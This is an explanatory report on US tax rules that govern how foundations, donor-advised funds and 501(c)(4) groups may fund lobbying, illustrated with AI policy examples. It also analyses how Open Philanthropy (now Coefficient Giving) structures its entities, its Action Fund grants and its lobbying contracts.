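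| 2 | $20,000 | $180,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |

If the grant is counted by what the foundation pays each year, it is $10,000 over the limit in the first year. Dividing it equally keeps it within the limit in all three years, though only just in the third. If the charity had planned even slightly more lobbying that year, the equal division would have exceeded the limit too, and the foundation would have needed to change the amount or the payment schedule. An AI policy project could easily follow the same pattern, with two years of research and then a push for a bill.

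### Relying on the charity's budget

The foundation applies the formula to the charity's planned spending, and it can rely on the charity's figures unless it doubts them or reasonably should. In one of the regulation's examples, a charity's budget lists ordinary costs such as salaries, printing and postage without marking any of them as lobbying. The foundation can still rely on a separate statement, signed by an officer of the charity, that 30 per cent of the total will go on lobbying.

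If the charity ends up lobbying more than it planned, the foundation still owes no tax on that year's grant. For example, suppose a foundation pays a university to study the environmental effects of pesticides, under a budget that includes no lobbying. The university then uses part of the grant to send someone to testify in Congress on a pesticide bill. The foundation has not made a taxable expenditure, because it had no reason to doubt the budget when it made the grant.

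Once a foundation learns that a charity has spent more on lobbying than it budgeted, the foundation can no longer rely on that budget. The regulation gives the example of a three-year grant of $40,000 a year to a project that costs $100,000 a year and plans to spend half of that on lobbying. After the first year, the foundation discovers that the project spent $90,000 on lobbying. The foundation owes no tax on the first instalment and can stop paying. If it pays the second instalment anyway and the project again spends $90,000 on lobbying, $30,000 of that payment is a taxable expenditure, because only $10,000 of the project's costs were for anything else. The initial tax is $6,000.

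Learning about a grantee's lobbying is therefore riskier for a foundation when it funds a project than when it gives general support. This may tempt some funders not to ask. The law does not require a public charity to send a final report on a project grant, according to Alliance for Justice, and a foundation does not need to know which activities its own dollars paid for. But it cannot ignore what it already knows. If a project's stated aim is to pass a bill, for example, a budget that includes no lobbying would look odd.

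The charity has the harder job of working out which costs belong on the lobbying line of its budget. It must use the federal tax definition of lobbying, not the one in the Lobbying Disclosure Act. Alliance for Justice counts staff time spent preparing for a meeting with a legislator, a share of overheads, and research done solely to draft sample legislation. A think tank that counted only the meetings themselves could badly understate its lobbying. Some foundations leave a margin for error by giving no more than, say, 85 per cent of the non-lobbying budget, which would be $340,000 for the AI testing project.

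### How much the charity itself may lobby

A public charity can choose between two limits on its lobbying. It can make the 501(h) election, named after a section of the tax code, and accept a limit in dollars. Otherwise, it falls under an older rule that lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of what it does.

The limit under the 501(h) election depends on the charity's "exempt purpose expenditures", which are roughly what it spends on its charitable work, including administration and lobbying. The U.S. Code leaves out the costs of a separate fundraising unit and payments to outside fundraisers. The allowance is a falling percentage of the total. For a charity with $3 million of these expenditures, the calculation is:

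| Part of the year's spending | Share the charity may spend on lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $1,500,000 | 5% | $75,000 |
| **Total: $3,000,000** | | **$300,000** |

The charity can spend the whole $300,000 on direct lobbying, but no more than a quarter of it, here $75,000, on grassroots lobbying.

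If the charity goes over either limit, it pays a 25 per cent tax on the excess, or on the larger excess if it goes over both. If it spends $320,000 on lobbying, including $100,000 on grassroots lobbying, it is $20,000 over the total limit and $25,000 over the grassroots limit, so it owes 25 per cent of $25,000, or $6,250. According to the IRS, it loses its tax exemption only if its lobbying, averaged over four years, exceeds 150 per cent of either limit. For a charity whose annual spending stays at $3 million, those thresholds are $450,000 a year for all lobbying and $112,500 for grassroots lobbying.

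A charity that has made the election may spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying, however large it is. A charity reaches this cap when its annual spending is $17 million. The allowance falls from 10 per cent of the budget for a charity that spends $3 million to 2.5 per cent for one that spends $40 million. Splitting into two charities under common control doesn't raise the cap, because the tax code treats affiliated charities as one. Congress set the cap in 1976 and has never raised it, although prices have risen more than fivefold since.

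A charity makes the election by filing the one-page Form 5768 at any time in the tax year, and the election stays in force until the charity revokes it. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* notes that churches and private foundations cannot make the election.

Even if private foundations supply all $3 million of the charity's budget as general support, the charity may spend $300,000 of it on lobbying, provided it still qualifies as a public charity. None of the foundations owes any tax as a result.

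### The "substantial part" test

A charity that does not make the election has no fixed dollar limit on its lobbying. The IRS looks at all the facts, including how much time paid staff and volunteers spend on lobbying and how much money the charity spends on it. Under the election, volunteers' unpaid time doesn't count toward the limit because the charity spends no money on it.

Congress has never defined "substantial". MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, cites a 1955 case that found 5 per cent of a charity's time and effort to be insubstantial. The case is a useful reference point but not a safe harbour, and it doesn't establish whether 8 or 12 per cent would also be insubstantial.

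The penalties are also harsher. A charity can lose its exemption for a single year of excessive lobbying. It then owes a 5 per cent tax on that year's lobbying spending, and managers who agreed to the spending knowing the charity would probably lose its exemption can owe another 5 per cent. The IRS said in 1990 that Congress created the election partly because people believed the vague test allowed subjective and selective enforcement.

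The election looks clearly better for a small or medium-sized AI policy group that wants to lobby. The choice is harder for a very large charity. One that spends $60 million a year might reasonably think that $2 million of lobbying, about 3 per cent of its budget, is insubstantial, but the election would limit it to $1 million.

### Why foundations ban lobbying anyway

Many foundations' grant agreements forbid the charity to spend any of the money on lobbying. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nine in 10 foundations say they provide aid for advocacy efforts* reports a survey in which 54 per cent of foundation leaders said their agreements prohibited or limited lobbying.

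The law does not require a foundation to ban lobbying in its grants to public charities. According to the IRS's 2004 letter, a foundation needs such a clause only if the recipient is not a public charity (a 501(c)(4) organisation, for example), or if the foundation earmarks the money for use by an organisation that is not one. Alliance for Justice calls a ban on lobbying in other grants "unnecessarily restrictive". Its *Philanthropy Advocates Investing in Change in Texas* (2022) suggests that the foundation instead state that it has not earmarked the funds for lobbying.

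If a grant agreement says only that the money is not earmarked for lobbying, the charity can still decide to spend it on lobbying. If the agreement bans using the grant for lobbying, the charity has to pay for any lobbying with other money and keep records showing that it did.

The effect of a lobbying ban in a grant agreement depends on how much unrestricted money the charity has. If $500,000 of the $3 million charity's funding comes with a ban, it can still spend up to its full $300,000 limit on lobbying. If $2.9 million comes with a ban, it can spend at most $100,000, which would use all its unrestricted money. In a small field with one dominant funder, the wording of that funder's grant agreements could restrict lobbying more than the tax code does.

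Lawyers still have reasons to advise a ban, most clearly for project grants. If a project includes lobbying and the foundation has not collected a budget and applied the formula, the IRS might treat the grant as earmarked for lobbying. A ban removes that risk without the paperwork. It also makes sense when it is unclear whether the recipient is a public charity, or when a foundation wants one template for all its grants, including those that must include a ban.

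Foundations probably also ban lobbying because their lawyers have little to lose by being strict. The foundation would pay the penalty if a grant went wrong, while a ban mostly hurts the charity. But a ban adds nothing to the foundation's tax protection when it has already made a proper general support grant or stayed within the project formula, so banning lobbying in those cases is a choice, even if the foundation describes it as legal compliance.

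### Changes in the law up to late 2026

These rules have been stable. The penalty rates in section 4945 date from 2006, and the last amendment to the section, in 2014, only removed an obsolete reference to years before 1970. The limits under the 501(h) election were also unchanged when Political Law Briefing (2026) set them out in June 2026.

Congress came closer to changing foundations' taxes than to changing the rules on how they may fund lobbying. The 2025 tax bill originally would have raised the tax on the largest foundations' endowments by 600 per cent. Two Republican senators and a coalition of funders and nonprofits got the increase removed before President Trump signed the bill that July, according to Fortune's *600% tax hike on private foundations cut from Trump's BBB* (2025).

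In July 2026 the House Ways and Means Committee advanced four bills on tax-exempt organisations. As EY's *House Ways and Means Committee advances legislation on exempt-organization transparency* (2026) describes them, none would change section 4945, but two could affect the charities that foundations support:

- H.R. 9771 would heavily tax many nonprofits that give money to a 501(c)(4) organisation within two years of accepting a gift from a foreign national. Independent Sector's *House committee advances nonprofit bills in partisan markup* warns that a single foreign gift could keep a charity out of lobbying coalitions, which often take the 501(c)(4) form.
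- H.R. 9721 would make fiscal sponsors disclose each project they manage, with the amounts and activities involved. It would also tax sponsors that merely pass money along without exercising control over it.

Every Republican on the committee voted for the bills and every Democrat voted against them. Independent Sector thought it highly uncertain that the bills would pass even the House. On 30 September 2026 the Senate passed a separate bill with some protections for organisations seeking or trying to keep nonprofit status, but The NonProfit Times' *U.S. Senate Passes Bill With NPO Protection Provisions* called its future that session "dubious".

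## What rules apply to donor-advised funds, social welfare organisations and a donor's own money?

The 20 per cent tax on lobbying under section 4945 applies only to private foundations. A grant from a donor-advised fund comes from the sponsor, a public charity with its own lobbying limit. If a donor recommends a grant to an AI policy group and the group spends part of it on lobbying, nobody owes tax under section 4945.

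A sponsor can earmark a grant for lobbying. Alliance for Justice's *How Can Foundations Support Policy Change* explains that the money then counts as lobbying twice, once for the sponsor and again for the charity that spends it. A sponsor that has made the 501(h) election can avoid counting a grant as its own lobbying by following the foundation rules for general support and project grants.

Earmarking grants for lobbying is hardly practical for a large sponsor. Under the election, one such grant of $1 million would use up the sponsor's lobbying allowance for the whole year, even if the sponsor manages billions of dollars for thousands of donors.

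### Section 4966

Congress created separate penalties for donor-advised funds in the same 2006 law that doubled the penalties on foundations. Section 4966 of the U.S. Code makes the sponsor pay 20 per cent of any "taxable distribution". A manager who agreed to the payment knowing it was taxable owes 5 per cent, up to $10,000. The section imposes no further 100 per cent tax for failing to correct the mistake, and no tax on the donor who recommended the grant.

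Whether a grant is taxable depends mainly on who receives it:

- A grant to a public charity is not taxable, with an exception for some charities that exist to support other charities.
- A grant to a 501(c)(4) organisation or a company is taxable unless it has a charitable purpose and the sponsor exercises expenditure responsibility, a set of checks and reports described below.
- A payment to an individual is always taxable, however charitable the purpose.

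A donor-advised fund cannot make grants to individuals, so it cannot pay a researcher to spend a year in a Senate office, though it can support a charity that runs a fellowship programme. A private foundation can pay fellows itself if the IRS has approved its selection procedure in advance, according to *Proactive Grantmaking Can Reach Beyond the Public Charity Grantee* (Adler, 1997), a lawyer's guide to grants of this kind.

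### The Treasury's 2023 proposal

The statute leaves open whether lobbying can be a charitable purpose. Charities may do some lobbying in support of their missions, which suggests that it can be, but a charity that does too much loses its exemption, which suggests that it can't.

The Treasury took the second view in regulations it proposed in November 2023. Under the proposal, a grant has no charitable purpose if it pays for an activity that, on a large enough scale, would make a charity lose its tax exemption. Lobbying and electioneering are both such activities.

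Under the proposal, a sponsor that gave a 501(c)(4) organisation $1 million to lobby for the imaginary AI testing bill would owe $200,000 in tax, however carefully it monitored the grant. It would also owe tax if it used money from the account to hire a lobbying firm directly, because the proposal counts almost any payment as a distribution. Grants to public charities would stay exempt. The Treasury reasoned that letting these accounts pay for lobbying would undermine both the limits on charitable deductions and the restrictions on foundations.

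Under the proposal, the IRS would also treat a chain of grants as one distribution if someone planned the chain to get a result that section 4966 is supposed to prevent. In the Treasury's example, a donor arranges for a charity to pay individuals the donor has chosen, then recommends a grant to that charity. The same reasoning would probably apply to a charity that agreed in advance to pass the money to a 501(c)(4) organisation for lobbying, but it shouldn't apply to one that received a general grant and decided for itself to lobby.

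United Philanthropy Forum (2024) asked the Treasury to clarify that certain payments, including those used for lobbying, are not taxable distributions, and to state in the final rules that fiscal sponsorships are not donor-advised funds. If a new AI group operates under a fiscal sponsor and its donors keep a say in how it spends their gifts, its account might meet the proposal's broad definition of a donor-advised fund. The sponsor could then owe tax on the group's lobbying and conceivably on its salaries, since the Treasury rejected a request to exclude employees' pay from the definition of a distribution.

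The rules were still not final on 8 May 2026, according to the Council on Foundations' *Taxes on Taxable Distributions from Donor Advised Funds under Section 4966*. That month the Council on Foundations (2026) listed final regulations among the guidance it wanted from the Treasury.

It is unclear whether final regulations under section 4966 are close. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Treasury and IRS 2025-2026 Priority Guidance Plan* lists them among the government's projects for that year. The blog's *Treasury and IRS 2026-2027 Priority Guidance Plan* (2026), which covers the plan released on 29 September, mentions only "guidance" on "certain donor advised fund arrangements". But the blog covers only some of the plan's 121 projects, so the change in wording is weak evidence that the Treasury has dropped the final regulations.

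Until then, sponsors may rely on the proposal but do not have to follow it. The final rules would apply to any tax year that ends after their publication. If the Treasury published them in November, they could cover a grant a sponsor made in January of the same year.

### Sponsors' own rules

Section 4966 allows a sponsor to pay for a 501(c)(4) organisation's research if the sponsor completes the required paperwork. Many sponsors still refuse to fund 501(c)(4) organisations at all, so a donor who is told that donor-advised funds "can't" support such a group may be hearing the sponsor's own policy rather than the law.

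The policy makes sense for a sponsor that handles thousands of small grants. The sponsor can confirm in minutes that a recipient is a public charity, and under the proposed regulations a manager who checked the IRS's online search tool would generally not be negligent. A grant to a 501(c)(4) organisation requires an agreement and reports, and the sponsor often receives a modest fee.

A donor who dislikes one sponsor's policy may be able to move the money to another sponsor, because section 4966 does not tax transfers between donor-advised funds. But if the final regulations exclude lobbying from charitable purposes, no sponsor can change that through its own policy.

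### How a foundation can fund a 501(c)(4) organisation

The two safe routes for foundation grants, general support and the project formula, apply only when the recipient is a public charity. When a private foundation funds a 501(c)(4) organisation, the grant must have a charitable purpose, the foundation must exercise expenditure responsibility, and the recipient must agree not to lobby with the money. This rules out general support, which would leave the recipient free to lobby.

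Adler divides expenditure responsibility into four steps:

1. The foundation looks into the recipient's history, experience and managers, and keeps a written record. It can skip this if the recipient has used and reported on its earlier grants properly.
2. The recipient signs an agreement to spend the grant only on its stated purpose, repay anything it spends otherwise, keep records and let the foundation inspect them. It also promises not to use the money to lobby or to influence an election.
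3. The recipient reports each year on its spending and progress.
4. The foundation describes the grant on Form 990-PF, its annual return to the IRS, including how much the recipient has spent and whether it has diverted any of the money.

The recipient must also keep the grant in a separate fund for charitable purposes.

Inadequate paperwork can itself make a grant taxable. Adler cites a 1989 case in which the Tax Court found a taxable expenditure because the foundation, though it had overseen the grant, had not documented the oversight as the law required. A foundation need not verify the recipient's reports unless it has reason to doubt them. But if it learns that the recipient is misusing the money and does nothing, an otherwise proper grant becomes a taxable expenditure.

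The ban covers only what tax law counts as lobbying, so a foundation could still pay a 501(c)(4) organisation to write a balanced report that endorses the testing bill, or to press an agency for stricter rules on AI companies. The organisation can also lobby with other donors' money. If the foundation spends $400,000 on research that the organisation would otherwise have paid for itself, the organisation can spend another $400,000 on lobbying. The foundation owes no tax on this as long as the organisation keeps the grant separate and spends it as agreed.

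Nonprofit Law Blog reports that the Treasury's 2026–27 plan includes new regulations on expenditure responsibility, listed under deregulation and burden reduction. The regulations may reduce paperwork, but they could not let foundations pay for a 501(c)(4) organisation's lobbying, because that restriction is in the statute.

### What giving up the deduction buys

A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without limit, do some election work and accept gifts earmarked for a particular bill. Its donors get no charitable deduction, but since 2015 they have not owed federal gift tax on these gifts. A donor who gives shares that have risen in value also avoids capital gains tax on the increase.

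A limited liability company can also fund a 501(c)(4) organisation without exercising expenditure responsibility. The company's owners usually pay tax on its income as if they had earned it themselves.

The value of the lost deduction depends on the donor. For example, a donor with an income of $10 million might give $1 million in cash to a public charity in 2026 and make no other charitable gifts. Under current federal law, the donor cannot deduct the first $50,000 (0.5 per cent of income), and deducting the rest saves at most 35 cents in the dollar. The deduction therefore saves $332,500, so the gift costs the donor $667,500, compared with $1 million if it went to a 501(c)(4) organisation.

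A donor who has already reached the annual limits on deductions loses little tax benefit by giving more money to a 501(c)(4) organisation, although they could instead give it to a charity and carry the excess deduction forward for up to five years.

### One gift through five channels

A hypothetical AI advocacy group has two arms. One is a public charity that has made the 501(h) election and will spend $3 million this year, including any gift from our donor, so it may spend up to $300,000 on lobbying. The other is a 501(c)(4) organisation that works full-time to pass the testing bill. The donor has $1 million to give, directly or through another organisation.

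| Channel | What the $1 million may buy | Is it deductible? | What becomes public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | General support for the charity, which may use up to $300,000 of it to lobby; or charitable work by the 501(c)(4) arm, but no lobbying | Yes, when the donor gives to the foundation | The grant, and the names of the foundation's main donors |
| Donor-advised fund | Much the same, if the sponsor agrees | Yes, when the donor gives to the sponsor | The sponsor's grant, but not the donor or the account |
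| Grantmaking public charity | The same, plus lobbying by either arm within the grantmaker's own limit | Yes, when the donor gives to the grantmaker | The grant and the grantmaker's total lobbying, but not the donor |
| 501(c)(4) funder | Up to $1 million of lobbying by the 501(c)(4) arm | No | The grant, but not the donor |
| Personal cheque | General support for the charity, or up to $1 million of lobbying by the 501(c)(4) arm | Only if it goes to the charity | Usually nothing that names the donor |

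The $300,000 figure overstates how much lobbying a gift to the charity adds. Without the gift, the charity would spend $2 million and could put $250,000 of that into lobbying, so the extra $1 million raises its ceiling by only $50,000. If the charity already had enough unrestricted money to lobby up to its limit, the gift can add at most $50,000 of lobbying. It could add more if the charity's other funders had all banned lobbying with their grants.

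Tax savings do not close this gap. For the donor with an income of $10 million, giving $1 million to the 501(c)(4) arm costs about as much after tax as giving $1.5 million to the charity, which would raise the charity's lobbying ceiling by about $75,000. The deduction makes sense for a donor who wants research, but probably not for one who mainly wants a bill passed.

The third channel works as described only if the donor gives up control. If the donor keeps the right to advise on an identifiable pot of money, it is likely to be a donor-advised fund, and section 4966 applies. In one of the Treasury's examples, fifteen unrelated people set up a fund and all sit on the committee that advises on its grants. This is a donor-advised fund, and it would still be one if only three of them served each year in rotation. In another, more than 100 people give to a fund for the poor of one city, and a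 committee of local experts advises on it. No committee member is a significant contributor, and the fund is not a donor-advised fund.

Someone searching public filings for one donor's AI policy giving would find the grants from the donor's foundation but could easily miss money given through the other channels. A 501(c)(4) organisation's lobbying may appear in the federal lobbying register, but its annual return does not publicly identify its donors. Donors and recipients can choose to publish more.

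The choice of channel is also hard to reverse. A donor who has put money into a foundation cannot take it back and give it personally to the 501(c)(4) arm. Moving the money from the foundation to a donor-advised fund does not solve the problem, because if the foundation and the fund's sponsor agreed that the money would pay for lobbying, the foundation would be earmarking it. Donors who have given most of their wealth to a foundation can fund unlimited lobbying only from what they kept.

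## How did Open Philanthropy divide its work among legal entities, and does it lobby itself?

The Action Fund, which can lobby without limit, dates from 2016, when Open Philanthropy was still a project inside GiveWell and not yet a separate legal entity. By the end of 2024, the fund had spent about $348 million, part of it on ballot campaigns and fights over particular bills in fields such as housing, criminal justice and farm animal welfare. It has also hired lobbyists to represent Open Philanthropy itself. Where their known filings list a subject, it is pandemic policy or foreign aid, not AI.

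### Why the grantmakers work for a company

Open Philanthropy separated from GiveWell on 1 June 2017. GiveWell sold the project's assets to a new company, the Open Philanthropy Project LLC, for $2.65 million, and 15 employees moved to the new company. Because Tuna and GiveWell's two executive directors, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, were about to help run the buyer, GiveWell's board kept all three out of the decision and hired a valuation firm to estimate a fair price.

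A private foundation with its own staff would have been the more conventional choice. Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, explained that the team decided against it because they did not want to rule out recipients over their tax status. They had already recommended an investment in Impossible Foods, which makes plant-based meat, and money for housing advocacy by Greater Greater Washington, a 501(c)(4) organisation. Becoming a foundation would have made gifts towards the running costs deductible, but it would also have limited the time staff could spend on some such opportunities. The team valued the flexibility more than the tax benefit.

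Karnofsky also raised the possibility of recommending political contributions, for instance to district attorney candidates who favoured criminal justice reform.

He did not spell out the problem with staff time, but the lobbying rules probably explain much of it. A foundation's payroll counts as foundation spending, so if a programme officer spent a month designing a campaign for a housing bill, the IRS could ask whether that month's salary was a taxable expenditure, even if another donor paid for the campaign. A company that pays its staff with money for which nobody has claimed a tax deduction does not face this risk.

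The company does not file the annual return that nonprofits file, so outsiders cannot look up what its AI policy grantmakers earn or how much of their time they spend with officials. Karnofsky promised that the organisation would keep publishing its reasoning on many grants, but this disclosure is voluntary.

Karnofsky expected the vast majority of recommendations to remain eligible for charitable money, so this was not a plan for a large political operation. The choice still matters for the later dispute over AI legislation because, since 2017, the company's staff have been able to investigate a lobbying group and recommend a grant to it, with tax law restricting only which entity could pay.

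### What each entity does

| Entity | Job | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving LLC | Employs most of the people who investigate and recommend grants | No nonprofit tax return |
| Coefficient Giving Research | Employs most of the researchers | Form 990, with the highest salaries |
| Good Ventures Foundation | Pays for grants; has no staff | Form 990-PF, with its grants |
| Donor-advised funds | Pay for grants | The sponsor's return, which does not link a grant to an account |
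| Coefficient Giving Advisors | Pools money from several donors and makes grants | Form 990, with its larger US grants |
| Action Fund | Pays for grants and contracts that may involve lobbying; has no staff | Form 990, with its larger US grants but not its donors |

The research nonprofit spent $7.3 million in 2024, up from $2.7 million two years earlier, according to ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy*, a compilation of its tax returns. About two-thirds went to salaries. Donors can deduct gifts to the nonprofit, so they can get a tax benefit for funding its researchers that they gave up for funding the grantmakers.

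Staff are not strictly divided. The nonprofit's best-paid employees in 2024 included researchers such as David Roodman and Tom Davidson, but also two senior programme officers, a title that grantmakers usually hold.

Coefficient Giving Advisors, the public charity, holds funds that several donors pay into. According to Open Philanthropy, these included the Lead Exposure Action Fund and the Abundance and Growth Fund when the charity had its old name. The funds can support some lobbying, but far less than the separate Action Fund can.

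In 2024, the Action Fund and the research nonprofit had the same directors (Tuna, Moskovitz, Berger, Karnofsky and Divesh Makan) and the same treasurer, Tom Van Loben Sels. The Action Fund pays none of them. It is a separate organisation for tax purposes, but its board is very unlikely to have a different view of AI policy from the funder's.

### The Action Fund's money

ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* gives these figures from the organisation's Form 990 returns, rounded here to the nearest $0.1 million:

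| Year | Contributions received | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $55.2m | $5.0m | $50.1m |
| 2017 | None | $11.2m | $39.4m |
| 2018 | $4.8m | $12.0m | $32.8m |
| 2019 | $1.3m | $24.1m | $10.7m |
| 2020 | $16.0m | $15.0m | $12.0m |
| 2021 | $66.5m | $89.3m | −$13.3m |
| 2022 | $48.8m | $55.3m | −$18.5m |
| 2023 | $77.7m | $77.5m | −$16.7m |
| 2024 | $79.3m | $58.6m | $7.8m |

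The Action Fund lived mostly on its first year's money until 2020. About four-fifths of its spending has come since then.

The Action Fund was a small part of the funder's giving in the early years. InfluenceWatch's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund (OPAF)*, a profile on a site critical of left-leaning funders, lists $1.17 billion in grants across the funder's entities by September 2020. The Action Fund's expenses up to the end of that year were $67 million, at most about 6 per cent of the total.

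The Action Fund evidently records a grant as an expense when it promises the money, so its negative balances from 2021 to 2023 do not mean that it was running out of cash. It owed grantees $46.6 million at the start of 2024 and $32.8 million at the end, so it paid out roughly $72 million that year, more than its reported expenses of $58.6 million.

Siviq's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* reproduces the data from the 2024 return, and its totals match ProPublica's. That year's contributions were a single gift of publicly traded shares worth $79.3 million. The data do not identify the donor, but Moskovitz and Tuna are the obvious candidates.

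The 2024 expenses break down as follows:

- $18.8 million in grants to foreign recipients
- $16.7 million in grants to US organisations
- $1.9 million in grants to individuals in the US
- $20.7 million in fees for services, including $11.9 million for "grant administration" and $8.8 million for project consulting
- about $0.6 million in taxes, legal fees and other costs

The largest contractor was Philanthropic Services Corp, which received $12.5 million for grant administration. Siviq's data do not show which projects that payment covered. The Action Fund's listed US grants made up less than a third of its spending that year.

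The Action Fund also reported $1.2 million of political expenditure on the return, which means spending on elections, not lobbying. It owed $251,979 in tax on that amount, which is the 21 per cent corporate rate applied after a $100 allowance.

The same calculation seems to explain some of the Action Fund's unlabelled debts. The fund had "other liabilities" of $209,979 at the end of 2022, according to Intellispect's data from that year's return, and $314,979 a year later. Those are exactly the taxes due on election spending of $1 million and $1.5 million. The fund probably spent those amounts on elections in 2022 and 2023, although the match doesn't prove it.

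### Lobbying grants outside AI

Lobbying is an accepted use of the Action Fund's money. According to the description of its work in the 2024 return, grantees and contractors may carry out "direct or grassroots lobbying" alongside research and public education. The returns do not include a total for how much lobbying grantees do.

The stated purposes of individual grants are better evidence. The table lists some of the larger or more revealing grants. The 2024 entries come from Siviq and the 2022 entry from Intellispect. The 2023 entries come from Kindora, a grant-search site. Kindora dates the grants in the 2024 return to 2025, so the grants it dates to 2024 almost certainly belong to 2023.

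| Field | Recipient | Stated purpose | Amount and year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | Accountable Justice Action Fund | General support | $6.3m (2022), $11.5m (2023), $6.4m (2024) |
| Housing | California YIMBY | General support | $3.0m (2023) |
| Housing | Open New York | General support | $2.0m (2023) |
| Malnutrition | Malnutrition Advocacy Fund | Advocacy for cost-effective measures | $7.7m (2023) |
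| Farm animals | Competitive Markets Action | Opposing the EATS Act | $0.6m (2023) |
| Farming | Competitive Markets Action | Farm Bill advocacy | $0.6m (2024) |

The grants to Competitive Markets Action are the clearest case because they name bills in Congress. If Good Ventures Foundation had made a grant on those terms, it would very probably have owed the penalty tax. A smaller grant of $80,000 to Abundant Housing LA in 2022 was for "lawmaker engagement on housing issues", which sounds like lobbying but could include meetings that don't discuss a specific proposal.

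It is harder to tell how the general support grants were used. A group such as California YIMBY may spend the money on lobbying, research or rent, and the grant lists do not break down the spending. Still, the lists show that the funder was willing to give millions of dollars to advocacy groups without a ban on lobbying.

Ballot campaigns are a clearer case of lobbying, because the tax rules treat asking voters to support a measure as direct lobbying. In October 2018 the Action Fund gave $3 million to the campaign for California's Proposition 12, which set minimum space requirements for farm animals, according to SomaliScan's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*. The measure passed, and the Action Fund later paid a group to oppose the EATS Act, a bill in Congress that would have overridden state laws of this kind.

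SomaliScan's page lists the $3 million gift to Proposition 12 three times, all with the same date. These entries are probably duplicates, because three such gifts plus the other 2018 grants that InfluenceWatch lists would exceed the $12 million the Action Fund spent that year.

Those other grants included $750,000 to Floridians for a Fair Democracy, which campaigned to restore voting rights to most people with past felony convictions, and $800,000 to Reform LA Jails, which backed a county ballot measure. Kindora also records $3 million to Californians Against Pandemics for a ballot initiative.

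InfluenceWatch is less reliable on the Action Fund's overall record. It lists $128 million in criminal justice grants from the Action Fund by October 2020, nearly twice the fund's total spending by then. The site appears to have included grants that Open Philanthropy's charitable entities paid for, which fall under different lobbying rules from the Action Fund's own grants.

Some Action Fund money also went to AI groups, though its largest US grants in both 2023 and 2024 went to criminal justice. The funder knew how to pay for lobbying and had an entity that could do it. By law, Moskovitz and Tuna had to fund lobbying from wealth they still owned, not from the billions they had already given to charity.

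### Lobbyists for the funder itself

According to InfluenceWatch, the Action Fund first hired lobbyists to press its own views in 2021, which is different from making grants to groups that lobby. It paid the firm Tarplin, Downs & Young $110,000 that year to lobby for more government spending on pandemic prevention, and hired Arnold & Porter to lobby on rapid Covid-19 tests.

Its main lobbyist since then has been Kyle House Group, a Washington firm that works largely on global health and foreign aid. The funder published the contracts, which it does not usually do for contractors:

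- The first, from January 2023, was worth $230,000. It covered advice on aid policy strategy and advocacy for some of the funder's policy priorities, according to Open Philanthropy.
- The second, in 2024, was worth $900,000 and covered similar advice, plus advocacy for "select aid policy goals within the United States", in the words of Open Philanthropy.
- The third, in 2025, was worth $930,000. Open Philanthropy again listed it under global aid policy.

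The lobbying filings fit that description. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Open Philanthropy Action Fund* lists three bills from 2023 that came up in the firm's work: the FIGDA Act and the House and Senate versions of the bill that funds the State Department and foreign operations. The lobbyists contacted the Senate and the US Agency for International Development.

In its report for the first quarter of 2025, Kyle House Group (2025) disclosed $110,000 in income from the Action Fund. The report lists the issue area as foreign relations and describes the work as education and advocacy on US foreign assistance, "with a focus on cost-effectiveness and innovation". The firm contacted both houses of Congress and the State Department. The report does not mention AI.

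The disclosed lobbying, at $110,000 a quarter, comes to $440,000 a year, less than half the value of the 2025 contract if that contract ran for a year. The rest may have paid for strategic advice, which need not count as lobbying income. The Action Fund's return lists all $637,500 it paid to Kyle House Group in 2024 as project consulting, so it does not separate lobbying from advice.

Legis1, a political news and data service, reported two filings for the second quarter of 2026, each showing $110,000 from the Action Fund to Kyle House Group. It also reported that neither filing gives an area of interest. Its suggestion of a connection with AI is a guess based on the funder's support for fellowships for doctoral students in AI and its stated goal of making advanced AI safe.

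Foreign aid is a much better guess, given the firm's history with this client. In an article on another of the firm's clients, Legis1 reported that the Action Fund paid the firm $440,000 in the year to April 2026, more than any other client. The Malnutrition Advocacy Fund, a grantee of the Action Fund, paid the second-largest amount, $360,000. Together they supplied well over half of the firm's lobbying revenue.

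The two second-quarter filings may also report the same $110,000 payment. One payment of that size would match the usual quarterly rate, while two would mean the fee had doubled that quarter. One filing could easily be a duplicate or an amendment, so adding them to get $220,000 isn't justified without evidence that they cover separate work.

The funder lobbies on a small scale through an outside firm, Kyle House Group. A year of the firm's disclosed lobbying costs less than 1 per cent of what the Action Fund spent in 2024. The funder's grants to other organisations give it far more potential influence over legislation than its own lobbyists do.

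### Staff who deal with government

The funder's staff could increase its own contact with government on AI. In March 2026 it hired Zachary Atran, a former senior policy adviser to Representative Ted Lieu, to advise on US AI policy. According to Coefficient Giving's *Zachary Atran*, he worked in Congress on the bipartisan House Task Force on AI and a separate Democratic commission on AI. Before that he worked on technology policy at TechNet, a trade group for technology companies.

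Caleb Watney's appointment in July was a bigger change, because it put grantmaking and government relations under one person. According to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), he is the first person to hold the post and oversees US AI policy, the Abundance & Growth Fund and government relations. Luke Muehlhauser, who previously ran the US AI policy portfolio, helped recruit him and now focuses on AI governance and international policy, although his team may still make some US grants.

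Watney came from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank he co-founded and the funder supported early on. He soon began hiring grantmakers, operators and "policy entrepreneurs" for his team. In his statement on joining, he described philanthropy's job as building capable institutions and having "well-vetted ideas on the shelf and thoughtful people in the room". He did not mention lobbying or any bill.

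"Government relations" often includes lobbying, but the title alone does not show that Watney's team lobbies. If they work for the LLC, as the funder's grantmakers usually do, they could ask a senator to support an AI bill without triggering the foundation tax, as long as no foundation money paid for the work. They might not appear in the federal lobbying register if lobbying took up only a small part of their time, so a lack of filings would be weak evidence that they had not lobbied.

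Combining the two jobs creates a legal risk for Good Ventures. Suppose a team member discusses the AI testing bill with a Senate office, then recommends a general support grant from the foundation to a think tank lobbying for the same bill. That alone does not earmark the grant. But if the team member and the think tank have also been planning the campaign together, it becomes harder to show that they never agreed what the money was for. Making the grant from the Action Fund instead would avoid the problem.

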